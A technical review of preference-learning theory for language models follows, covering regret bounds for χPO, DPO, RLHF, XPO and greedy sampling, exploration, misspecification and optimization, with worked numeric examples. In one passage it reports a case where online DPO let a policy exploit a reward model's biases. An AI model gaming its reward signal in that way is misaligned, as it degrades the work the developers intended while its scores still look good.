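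This bound still contains the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. Viano and colleagues prove that adding a χ² penalty replaces it with the best policy's coefficient, provided the compared responses come from the reference policy. But they found that the penalty can make the algorithm "numerically unstable in practice", and their main algorithms use KL alone. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six comparisons with methods that included DPO. Those results support using ratings but don't test the χ² penalty.

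## What do the bounds say at the size of a language model?

Nothing in χPO's theorem limits the size of the network, so the theorem applies to a language model if its assumptions hold. Whether it rules anything out is a matter of arithmetic. With the best choice of β, the regret is at most a constant times

V e^(2R) √(C ln(|Π|/δ)/n).

Take a model with a billion 16-bit parameters and 100,000 comparisons. If Π contains every setting of the parameters, it has 2^(16 billion) members, and ln|Π| is about 1.11 × 10^10. Let the coverage coefficient C be 10, let rewards lie between 0 and 1 (so R = 1), and let the implicit rewards span at most V = 2. Without the constant, the bound is

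2 × 7.39 × √(10 × 1.11 × 10^10 / 10^5), or about 15,600.

No policy can lose more than 1 here, so every policy satisfies the bound, including one that always gives the worst response. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 2.4 × 10^15 comparisons, or roughly 300,000 from every person alive.

These rewards also span an unusually narrow range, so the best response would be preferred to the worst only 73% of the time. The table shows the effect of a wider range, with V still at 2R.

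| Reward range R | How often the best response beats the worst | Bound divided by the largest possible error | Comparisons needed for an error of R/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 15,600 | 2.4 × 10^15 |
| 2 | 88% | 115,000 | 1.3 × 10^17 |
| 3 | 95% | 850,000 | 7.2 × 10^18 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 46 million | 2.2 × 10^22 |

Huang and colleagues call the exponential factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that an algorithm can avoid this factor by collecting new comparisons as it learns, when choice probabilities are linear in known features. For a fixed error, raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies the comparisons in their bound by about 78,000, compared with 220 million in χPO's. But their bound also contains the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions, which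 is another 11 billion if we count a network's parameters in the same way.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

Most of the excess in the example comes from ln|Π|. Training chooses a policy after seeing the data, and with so many candidates, some could look good by luck, so the bound has to hold for all of them at once. A held-out test avoids this problem, which is why Hoeffding's inequality could give a margin of 0.06 from only 500 prompts.

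For the χPO bound to fall below 1 with 100,000 comparisons, 66 bits, or about four parameters, would have to be enough to specify any policy in the class. However, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use a similar approach to get useful bounds for billion-parameter models. They count the bits needed to describe how training changed the model, and ignore the parameters it did not change. Their rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, rather than from people's comparisons.

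Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that b bits describe the change, and that the model answers each of m training prompts k times. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average reward on new prompts is then at least its average on the training prompts minus

(1 + 1/√k) × √((b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With 128 bits, 10,000 prompts, 100 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 0.08. With 16 billion bits it would be about 820.

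The formula depends only on how long the change's description is, not on how the change was found. Zhu, Alur and Kang therefore first train a teacher model with far more adjustable numbers, then train a student to imitate it on the student's own outputs. For the student, they use a method that can adjust a model through as few as one number, and then round the result. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the original model's and within 6% to 11% of the trained model's.

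So a large model's bound need not be vacuous. But these bounds guarantee less than χPO's, because they limit the gap between performance on training prompts and on new ones, not the shortfall from the best policy. A developer could establish much the same thing by testing the model on a few thousand held-out prompts. Zhu, Alur and Kang note that the compression term disappears when the evaluation data played no part in choosing the model.

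We also can't simply put 128 bits into the χPO bound, because the bound assumes that Π contains the best policy under χPO's penalty, which is far less plausible for a class with so few members. Even if it did, the bound would be 1.4.

### Freezing everything but the last layer

A less drastic way to shrink the problem is to freeze the network and fit only the final layer of the reward model. With d features, the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues then has a regret of at most a constant times

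√((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n)) × coverage term,

leaving out a small adjustable term. The factor 1/γ is 2 + e^D + e^(−D), where D is the largest difference between two scores. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, which gives the following bounds before the coverage term.

| Largest score difference D | 100,000 comparisons | 1 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 30 | 9.6 |

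The regret can't exceed D, so the bounds in the first two rows are informative only once they fall below D, which happens somewhere between 100,000 and a million comparisons. An error of 0.1 at D = 1 would take about 11 million comparisons, roughly 200 million times fewer than in the χPO example.

The coverage term can undo much of this. Suppose that, for a single prompt, the best response's features differ from the method's fixed starting point about as much as the two responses in a typical recorded pair differ from each other. The term is then √4,096, or 64. The theorem averages the features over all prompts first, which can make the term much smaller, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the best policy.

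In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) argue that the linear assumption is a natural approximation because many developers freeze a pretrained network and train only a light layer on top. One advantage of this practice, in their work on privacy, is that it limits how much any one comparison can affect training, whereas DPO's gradients have no such limit.

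But freezing the network only guarantees that the fitted reward is linear in the features, and the theorem also requires the true reward to be linear in them. If two medical answers differ only in the dose, and the frozen features barely change with the number, no choice of weights will separate the safe answer from the dangerous one, however many labels are collected. Training the whole network could fix this by changing the features. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's developers trained the whole network, presumably for this reason. Adapting the features to the comparisons and then freezing them doesn't provide the guarantee either, at least when the same comparisons are used to fit the reward, because the theorem requires features chosen independently of the labels.

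Cho and Sun make two further assumptions that are hard to meet at this scale. The first is global coverage of the policies under consideration, and the second is that the features of compared responses differ in every direction by at least some minimum amount on average. The smaller this minimum is, the more comparisons their analysis requires. Because the features have a limited total size, 4,096 of them can't all vary much. Even if they vary equally, the theorem gives no bound at 95% confidence with fewer than about 740,000 comparisons.

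### A bound based on stability

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) say that features are unlikely to vary in every direction in practice because the prompts aren't diverse enough. Their analysis replaces the assumption of such variation with a weaker one, which they call feature coverage. Under this assumption, the part of any response's features that lies outside the directions explored by the training prompts must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of prompts.

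The proof rests on algorithmic stability, which measures how much the policy's penalized reward on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced and the policy is retrained. If the change is small, the policy can't depend much on any one training prompt, so its training performance is a reliable guide to its performance on new prompts. Li and colleagues show that, with n training prompts, the shortfall from the best policy then shrinks like 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. Gradient ascent achieves the same rate after n² steps, and stochastic gradient ascent after n⁴. For InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, that is about a billion steps and 10^18 steps, respectively. In simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, the shortfall followed the predicted rate.

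The bound is described as dimension-free because d doesn't appear in it, but it contains a constant that grows at least in proportion to the number of explored directions. The constant depends on the largest and smallest variances of the features along those directions, and because the total variance is limited, the smallest must shrink as more directions share it. With 100 such directions, 31,000 prompts and true rewards between −1 and 1, after dividing by the weight of the KL penalty, the bound is at least 60, while the error in that setting can't exceed 18.

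The analysis also leaves out a large part of preference learning, because it takes the true rewards as given and has no term for errors in a reward model fitted to comparisons. It assumes that rewards are linear and that the feature vectors of all the responses to a prompt are linearly independent. With 4,096 features, that can hold for at most 4,096 responses per prompt. Li and colleagues warn that anyone who applies such guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification could underestimate alignment errors. They add that a stable method will reproduce biases in its training data.

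### When the model class misses the truth

Compressing the update and freezing the features both make the bound smaller, but they also make realizability harder to defend. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out what happens to RLHF and DPO when realizability fails. They assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and judge a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

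A small example reproduces most of their results. The reference policy gives response A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −9, and β is 1. Suppose that a model can't represent the difference between B and C. A reward model with this limit has to give them the same score, and a policy with this limit has to multiply their probabilities by the same factor.

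| Which model can't tell B from C | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Only the policy | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Only the reward model | −0.60 | 0.46 |
| Both | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The unchanged reference policy scores −0.50. In the second row, RLHF has an accurate reward model, which gives B and C an average reward of −1, so RLHF cuts their combined share from 50% to 27%. DPO learns only from wins and losses, so how badly C lost has no effect. B beats A 73% of the time and C almost never does, but B appears four times as often as C, so together they win 58% of their comparisons with A. DPO therefore raises their combined share to 58%, which makes C more likely. In the third row, RLHF makes this mistake while fitting the reward model, and DPO avoids it because it doesn't need one.

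Shi, Zhou and colleagues prove that these rankings hold in general.

- If both classes contain the truth, RLHF and DPO reach the same best policy.
- If only the policy class misses it, RLHF still finds the best available policy. DPO is never better and sometimes worse, and in some cases collecting new comparisons during training (online DPO) doesn't close the gap.
- If only the reward class misses it, DPO finds the best policy and RLHF may not.
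- If both miss it and are equally expressive, the two methods tie, but online DPO can beat both because its comparisons come from the current policy. (It wouldn't in the example, where every available policy gives B and C in the same proportion.)
- If both miss it and one class is larger than the other, either method can win.

To use this list, a developer has to know which class, reward or policy, does not contain the true function. Shi, Zhou and colleagues think this is more likely to be the policy class, because a policy has a harder function to represent. Parameter counts might suggest the opposite, since InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion. But a reward model scores a finished text, while a policy has to assign a probability to the first word before the rest is written, so that probability must reflect the value of everything that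 could follow. Suppose a first word earns no reward itself, and the reference policy follows it equally often with continuations worth 0 and 2. At β = 1, the policy has to treat the word as worth ln(0.5 + 0.5e²), or 1.43, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

They tested the rankings on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and used another model to supply the true rewards. To weaken a policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken a reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. The results matched the theory when they weakened only one of the two. When they weakened both, a gap appeared, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak.

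### A case where RLHF needs fewer comparisons

The same difference between judging a text and writing it can matter even when both classes contain the truth. Shi, Zhou and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where the first token's reward depends on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. DPO's target for the first token mixes in the value of the second, so it generally depends on all d features. The reward model's estimation error is at most of order √(k ln d/n), while the policy's is at least of order d/n. For d = 4,096 and k = 10, the two rates compare as follows, leaving out constants.

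| Comparisons | Reward model: error at most | DPO: error at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 0.009 | 0.004 |

The advantage is large when data are scarce, but it is proven only up to about 200,000 comparisons, after which the first rate is the larger one. With another estimator, the reward model's error stays about 50 times below DPO's at any amount of data, but a direct search for the right 10 features would have to check about 4 × 10^29 combinations. The usual loss for reward models doesn't include either kind of penalty, so the theorem shows an advantage that reward models could exploit, but not that they do so in practice.

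In the accompanying experiment, GPT-2 Large learned from 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer. A separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit one as the data became scarcer. This fits the theory but doesn't show that sparse rewards are the reason.

### What a vacuous bound is still good for

Theorists can reply that these bounds are meant to compare methods and show what the error depends on, not to forecast its size. In the billion-parameter example, the standard choice of β in χPO's theorem is about 4,900, which would leave the model practically unchanged, whereas Huang and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.005. But the formula also implies that β should halve when the number of comparisons quadruples. The inflated factors don't affect this scaling rule, and a developer can try it.

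Two upper bounds alone can't show which method is better, because the larger one may only reflect a looser proof. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the regret of an online algorithm without optimism grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as an optimistic algorithm's does. The greedy algorithm's bound has an extra factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. It is unclear whether its actual regret is larger by that factor, so the two bounds don't settle which algorithm needs fewer comparisons.

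A sound comparison needs an upper bound for one method and a lower bound for the other on the same problem. Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound for χPO and a lower bound for DPO, but on a problem with only two prompts and two candidate reward functions. The logarithm that made the large bound vacuous is only ln 2 in that problem, so the comparison is informative. Applying the result to a language model means assuming that DPO fails there in the same way, by moving too much probability to responses the data barely cover. The theorem can't establish this assumption, so it has to be tested empirically.

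Chen, Chen and colleagues ran such a test for the exponential factor. They trace the factor to comparisons between responses of very different quality, whose nearly certain outcomes carry little information. They therefore predicted that online training would stall if the second response always came from the original model, because the current policy would nearly always win. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model as the judge, they trained one policy this way and another on pairs in which both responses came from the current policy. After two rounds, both policies beat the original model 87% of the time. After three, the first won 89.4% of the time and the second 91.2%, and the first policy's distribution of rewards had hardly changed since the second round. The difference in win rate is small, but it is in the direction predicted from a bound that is vacuous for any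 model of that size.

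## Does planned exploration pay?

An algorithm that collects comparisons while it trains has to decide which responses to compare. Theorists long held that it should seek out responses whose value is uncertain. Developers mostly do something simpler. They sample responses from the current model, have a person or an AI judge compare them, update the model and repeat. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

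Passive exploration requires little beyond generating the text, but annotators are unlikely to see a response that the model hardly ever writes. If the best response to a prompt has a probability of one in a million, there is only about a 2% chance that it appears in 10,000 pairwise comparisons. Planned exploration could find it sooner, but it requires estimating the reward model's uncertainty, searching for the responses with the most uncertain rewards, and labeling many that turn out to be bad.

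A small example shows how the approaches differ. Response A's score is known from the data to be 0. Response B's score is estimated at −0.5, with a standard error of 0.5. The reference policy produces each response half the time.

| Rule for the next response | Chance of trying B |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated score | 0% |
| Optimism: highest estimate plus two standard errors | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 16% |
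| Best KL-penalized policy for the estimates, β = 0.5 | 27% |
| Best KL-penalized policy for the estimates, β = 0.1 | 0.7% |

Novoseller and colleagues' algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which draws one reward function at random, weighted by plausibility, and acts as if it were true. The methods in the last two rows don't plan their exploration, but the KL penalty still keeps the policy trying B, at a rate that depends heavily on β.

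### Iterative learning with a KL penalty

In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) brought the theory closer to practice by analysing the KL-penalized objective that developers use. They treat each prompt as a round of a bandit problem and assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their algorithms cover three situations.

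- Offline, the comparisons are fixed and the algorithm uses pessimism, lowering each response's score by its uncertainty. In DPO, this becomes an extra margin inside the loss, equal to the difference in uncertainty between the preferred and the rejected response.
- In the hybrid setting, the algorithm starts with a fixed dataset and adds comparisons in batches. One response comes from the best policy for the current reward estimate and the other from the reference policy. There is no planned exploration, so the original data must already cover the best policy reasonably well.
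- Online, the algorithm may start with no data. The second response comes from an "enhancer", a policy that differs from the first in the directions the data cover least. It may move away from the first policy only as far as the information is worth, which means that β times the KL divergence between them can't exceed the uncertainty about their difference.

In the online setting, roughly d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons are enough to find a policy within ε of the best one, without any initial coverage. As before, γ shrinks quickly as the range of rewards grows. In the theorem, these comparisons span about d log d batches, which is more than 30,000 for 4,096 features, while the experiments used three batches.

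Running the method on a language model requires other approximations. The theory assumes a subroutine that returns the exact best policy for any reward function, but Xiong and colleagues use DPO instead. To estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's scores, they suggest training several reward models and measuring how much the models' scores differ. The enhancer is even harder to find, so they replace it with best-of-n sampling from the current policy, whose KL divergence from that policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8. This keeps the second policy close to the first, but it selects the response with the highest score, and that score may not be uncertain.

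The main experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model supplied both the labels and the final "gold" scores. DPO trained on 77,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 more over three rounds. A third method, multi-step RSO, fitted a reward model to the original comparisons, then used it to label new responses for DPO.

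| Method | New gold labels during training | Gold reward | Gold reward on prompts from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0 | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| DPO | 0 | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step RSO | 0 | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

GPT-4 preferred the hybrid model's responses to DPO's on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's on 13, with 45 ties. But multi-step RSO achieved about 85% of the hybrid method's gain over DPO without any new gold labels, so new responses seem to have mattered more than new labels. The experiment does not test planned exploration, because the hybrid method takes its second response from the reference policy.

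A larger experiment did use best-of-8 sampling. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model won 24.2% of its comparisons with a version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for response length. Offline DPO had a much lower win rate, but the experiment didn't include a run with ordinary sampling, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from best-of-8.

### An optimism term for DPO

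Xie and colleagues proved that passive exploration can fail in online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy. Their example has a single prompt with two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy learned in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8.

To see why, suppose β is 0.01 and the reference policy almost always answers A, with B having a probability of e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million. Always answering B incurs a KL penalty of 0.01 × 12.5, or 0.125, so if B's reward is higher by 0.5, the best policy answers B nearly every time. But online DPO keeps comparing A with itself and learns nothing until B appears, which is likely to take about 130,000 rounds. The failure depends strongly on β. The theorem's limit is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at 0.02 and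 36 billion at 0.005.

Their remedy, exploratory preference optimization (XPO), adds one term to DPO. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and another from the reference policy, and obtains a label. It then minimizes the DPO loss over all comparisons so far plus

α × sum of log π(y′) over the reference policy's responses y′,

where α sets the strength of the optimism. This term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy tends to give, which leaves more for others.

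The connection with optimism comes from the formula behind DPO, β log(π⋆/π₀) = r − β log Z. For a response with a given reward, a lower probability under π⋆ means a larger β log Z, which is the highest value any policy can achieve on the prompt. In the earlier three-response example, the best policy at β = 1 produces A, the most common response, 28% of the time. If C had a reward of 3 instead of 2, that figure would be 18%. When two policies fit the labels equally well, XPO therefore selects the one that implies better responses exist elsewhere.

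With a suitable α, the shortfall after T rounds is at most a constant times

(V + R) e^(2R) √(C_cov × log(|Π|T/δ) × log²T / T),

with probability at least 1 − δ. R is the range of rewards, V limits the implied rewards, and the class Π has to contain the best KL-penalized policy. C_cov measures how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy in the class. It is at most 2 in the two-response example, however rarely the reference policy answers B. The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), but the class size and e^(2R) remain, so it is as vacuous for a full-sized network as χPO's. Xie and colleagues also expect the loss to become harder to minimize as β shrinks, which is where exploration matters most.

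The XPO experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with three rounds of training and labels from a preference model. The control was the same procedure with α = 0.

| After three rounds | Without the optimism term | XPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.9% | 76.0% |

XPO was slightly behind on all three after the first round. Xie and colleagues warn that different random seeds can change the two chat results by 3 to 4 points, more than the gains in the table. They also evaluated another group's model, trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt. It scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, better than XPO on one benchmark and worse on the other. This simple heuristic required generating four times as many responses as XPO.

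### Why greedy sampling can be enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, from October 2025, removes optimism. Its online algorithm fits a reward function by maximum likelihood, finds the policy that maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty, and compares a response from that policy with one from the reference policy. This is enough for the logarithmic regret mentioned earlier, measured by true reward minus the KL penalty. The assumptions include Bradley-Terry choices, rewards between 0 and 1, and a finite class that contains the true reward function.

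The KL penalty makes this possible. With rewards between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. No candidate policy can therefore abandon a response entirely or favour one that the reference policy never gives. Ordinary sampling keeps collecting evidence about every response that matters, as it did for response B in the table at the start of this section.

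The penalty also reduces the loss from small errors in the scores. Without it, a slight error can switch the policy from the best response to another and lose the whole difference between them. With it, the policy changes gradually, and the loss is at most 1/β times an average squared error. In the three-response example at β = 1, overrating C by 0.1 causes a loss of 0.0011, and overrating it by 0.2 causes a loss of 0.0047, about four times as much. Squared errors shrink fast enough that their sum over T rounds grows like log T instead of √T.

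By the same argument, pessimism is unnecessary offline. If the data cover the reference policy, they also cover every candidate policy to within a known factor, and the number of comparisons needed grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Matching results exist for preferences that no hidden score can explain.

The difficulty is that the bound's constant grows exponentially with 1/β. The factor of e^(1/β) in the main theorem becomes (4/β)e^(2/β + 1) in the detailed proof. This is about 80 at β = 1 and 53 billion at β = 0.1, before multiplying by the complexity of the reward class. At β = 0.1, the bound is therefore uninformative for runs shorter than tens of billions of rounds. The accompanying simulations use six possible actions and β between about 0.33 and 1, so they don't test values of β as small as 0.1. At β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism.

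Xie and colleagues' example suggests that some exponential factor is unavoidable here, because greedy sampling also has to wait for B to appear if it starts with equal scores for both responses. But their example requires only about e^(1/(8β)) rounds, which is 3 or 4 at β = 0.1, so the number of rounds actually needed could lie anywhere in a huge range. Planned exploration can avoid the exponential factor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes another exploration scheme whose regret bound is polynomial in all the model's parameters.

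### How the KL penalty can be both sufficient and too weak

This result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' proof that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization, because the two measure different things. The greedy sampling result measures regret in reward minus the penalty at a fixed β, while Huang and colleagues count only true reward. In the three-response example, the best policy at β = 1 has no regret by the first measure, although it earns an average reward of only 1.06 out of a possible 2.

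| Result | What it measures | Comparisons needed for error ε | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, online | Reward minus KL penalty | In proportion to 1/ε² | In the reward range |
| XPO | Reward minus KL penalty | In proportion to 1/ε² | In the reward range |
| Greedy sampling | Reward minus KL penalty | In proportion to 1/ε | In 1/β |
| χPO | True reward | In proportion to 1/ε² | In the reward range |

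To approach the highest true reward, a developer has to lower β as data accumulate, and the greedy constant then dominates. The greedy method's offline bound on the shortfall contains the term e^(2/β)/n, where n is the number of comparisons. This term still shrinks, as n^(−1/3), if β is 3/ln n, but it grows if β falls faster than 2/ln n. So β can't fall faster than about 1/ln n. Since the penalty reduces true reward roughly in proportion to β, the guarantee on true reward also improves no faster than about 1/ln n.

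This is the rate that Huang and colleagues proved DPO can't beat on their two-prompt problem, so the two theories agree. As the number of comparisons grows from 1,000 to a million, 1/ln n only halves, while χPO's rate of 1/√n falls by a factor of about 32. A developer who is content with a large fixed β can rely on greedy sampling, but a developer who wants a policy far from the reference needs pessimism if the data are fixed, or planned exploration if people can label more comparisons.

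### Fresh samples or something more?

Training on fresh samples often helps, even without planned exploration. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarizes a comparison by Tang and colleagues in which online training had higher win rates than training on fixed data, and larger models did not close the gap. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but they wrote worse responses. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model did better with DPO on its own responses than on an existing dataset. For an 8-billion-parameter model, online training only matched the best offline checkpoints, but its results were steadier during training.

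Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain how this can happen without planned exploration. As the policy improves, its responses become more like the best policy's, so each batch covers those responses better than the last. For Bradley-Terry choices and a simple class of policies, they prove that the error of online DPO shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, provided each batch exceeds a size that depends on coverage. Any method that learns only from the initial policy's responses is slower. Learning a response that the model almost never writes would presumably still require enormous batches. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) likewise notes that online preference training can't solve the problem of a model rarely producing good behaviour.

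Fresh samples can also lead to worse results when a flawed reward model supplies the labels. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting point. The paper attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward model's biases during online training.

The strongest evidence for going further comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), in which Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced human annotators. Their algorithm updates its own reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. Several small networks on top of its reward model estimate that model's uncertainty, and the algorithm uses these estimates to choose which responses to compare.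 With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that, at a million labels, the reduction relative to offline RLHF would be a thousandfold.

The tenfold saving isn't due to exploration alone, because the two methods differ in several ways. For example, Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant to the signal for every response in the policy update. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and this "affirmative nudge" prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. They also found that updating the policy directly, without a reward model, was not competitive, which suggests that methods like online DPO may not be either. The simulated annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the saving with real people could be smaller.

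A more controlled comparison, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found almost no benefit from active selection. It ran online DPO on four models with up to 7 billion parameters and varied only how pairs were chosen for labelling. Active selection did not consistently raise win rates above those from random selection, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. Active selection helped most with Gemma-2B, the model most prone to collapse. In one harmlessness test, training on randomly selected pairs lowered that model's average benchmark score by 9.6 points, with wide variation between runs, while active selection left the score unchanged.

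This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which picks the prompts on which the model's outputs vary most, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. A large gap means that the model already gives one response a high probability of being preferred, whereas a method that followed the theory would choose pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree.

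Rules closer to the theory have reduced the number of labels needed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes ADPO, which matches DPO with half the queries by requesting a label only when the reward gap is poorly estimated. BAL-PM combines disagreement between reward models with a measure of how varied the prompts are, and needs 33% to 68% fewer labels. Estimating the uncertainty remains the weak point. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang and Tang (2026) argue that existing exploration bonuses are hard to estimate from the limited comparisons collected during training, so a policy may stop sampling barely tried responses too early. They compute a bonus from past data instead.

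The value of such savings depends on who does the labelling. Halving the number of labels could save a lot of money when a vendor supplies human annotators, even if choosing the pairs takes much more computing time. When the judge is another language model, a developer can often get more from the same budget by labelling twice as many random pairs.

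## Does training reach the solution the theorem describes?

Most guarantees for preference learning describe the exact minimum of a loss. χPO's theorem assumes that training finds this minimum, and the proof that DPO and RLHF share a best policy doesn't show that training with either method reaches that policy. In practice, developers adjust billions of weights in small steps and stop after a few passes through the data. If training tends to stop far from the minimum, a method with a worse objective could still produce the better model because its objective is easier to optimize.

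### Why win rate is the measure

Checking whether training reaches the theorem's solution requires a measure of success that does not depend on any one method's loss. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that, under two conditions, comparison data support only one kind of measure.

- Suppose there is a single prompt, the policy always gives one response and its opponent always gives another. The policy's score must then rise with the probability that people prefer its response.
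- The score of a mixture must be the average of the scores of its parts. A policy that answers A 30% of the time and B 70% of the time gets 30% of A's score plus 70% of B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give the same response, so the two conditions together leave only the average of

h(P(y over y₀)),

where y comes from the policy, y₀ comes from the opponent, and h is any increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h is the logarithm of the odds and people follow the Bradley-Terry model, it is the average reward, apart from a constant. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fails the second condition, because it counts pairs as often as they appear in the data, even if the policy would hardly ever write either response.

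The theorem leaves the choice of h open, and different choices can rank the same policies differently. Suppose one policy's responses all beat the opponent 60% of the time, while half of another policy's responses win 99% of the time and the other half win 10%. The first policy has the higher win rate (60% against 54.5%), but the second has the higher average log-odds (1.20 against 0.41). Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley-Terry model every h has the same best policy. In practice, however, all policies fall short of that optimum, so the choice of h can still affect how they rank.

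The second condition is also more restrictive than it looks, because it excludes any measure that gives extra weight to a policy's worst responses. One disastrous answer in a thousand lowers the ordinary win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### A lower loss can mean a worse policy

Zhang and Ranganath propose two properties that a training objective should have. Improving the objective should always improve some form of win rate, and the best policy should approach the highest possible win rate as the KL penalty for leaving the reference policy goes to zero. RLHF has both properties, apart from the effect of the KL penalty on the first, and so does Nash learning. DPO has only the second, and supervised training on the preferred response in each pair has neither.

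An example with one prompt and two responses, A and B, shows how DPO fails the first test. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, the reference policy produces each response half the time, and β is 0.1.

| Policy | DPO loss | Win rate against the reference policy | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.693 | 50% | 0.20 |
| A 99.99% of the time | 0.704 | 55% | 0.34 |

Moving from the second policy to the first would lower the loss but make the policy worse by both other measures. The second policy's log-ratios imply that people prefer A 72% of the time, and DPO's loss penalizes this overconfidence even though it barely harms the responses. The policy at the exact minimum doesn't have this problem, since it answers A about 98% of the time. The guarantee therefore holds for the minimum, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way.

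Supervised training has a different problem, which is that even perfect training does not get far. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, a model that imitates the winners perfectly has a win rate against the reference policy of

½ + 2 × variance of w(y),

where w(y) is the chance that response y beats a random response from the reference policy. This can't exceed two thirds, a figure it reaches when people always pick the better response and no two responses are equally good. Varied responses raise the variance, which is one reason Zhang and Ranganath recommend making the data for supervised training more diverse.

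### Two opposite rankings

RLHF therefore has the best objective, followed by DPO and then supervised training. Zhang and Ranganath found the reverse order for ease of optimization, with supervised training the easiest and RLHF the hardest. The table also lists the win rates that exact optimization would give in the earlier three-response example, where the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Method | Improving the objective improves win rate | Win rate at the exact optimum | Ease of optimization |
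|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes, apart from the KL penalty | 62% at β = 1, 72% at β = 0.5, approaching 80% as β falls | Hardest |
| DPO | No | Same as RLHF | Intermediate |
| Supervised training on preferred responses | No | 54% | Easiest |

Supervised training and DPO learn from a fixed set of texts, while RLHF learns from responses it samples itself, which makes each update noisy. In the three-response example, eight samples from the reference policy have a 43% chance of missing C, the best response, and an update based on a batch without C can only favour B over A.

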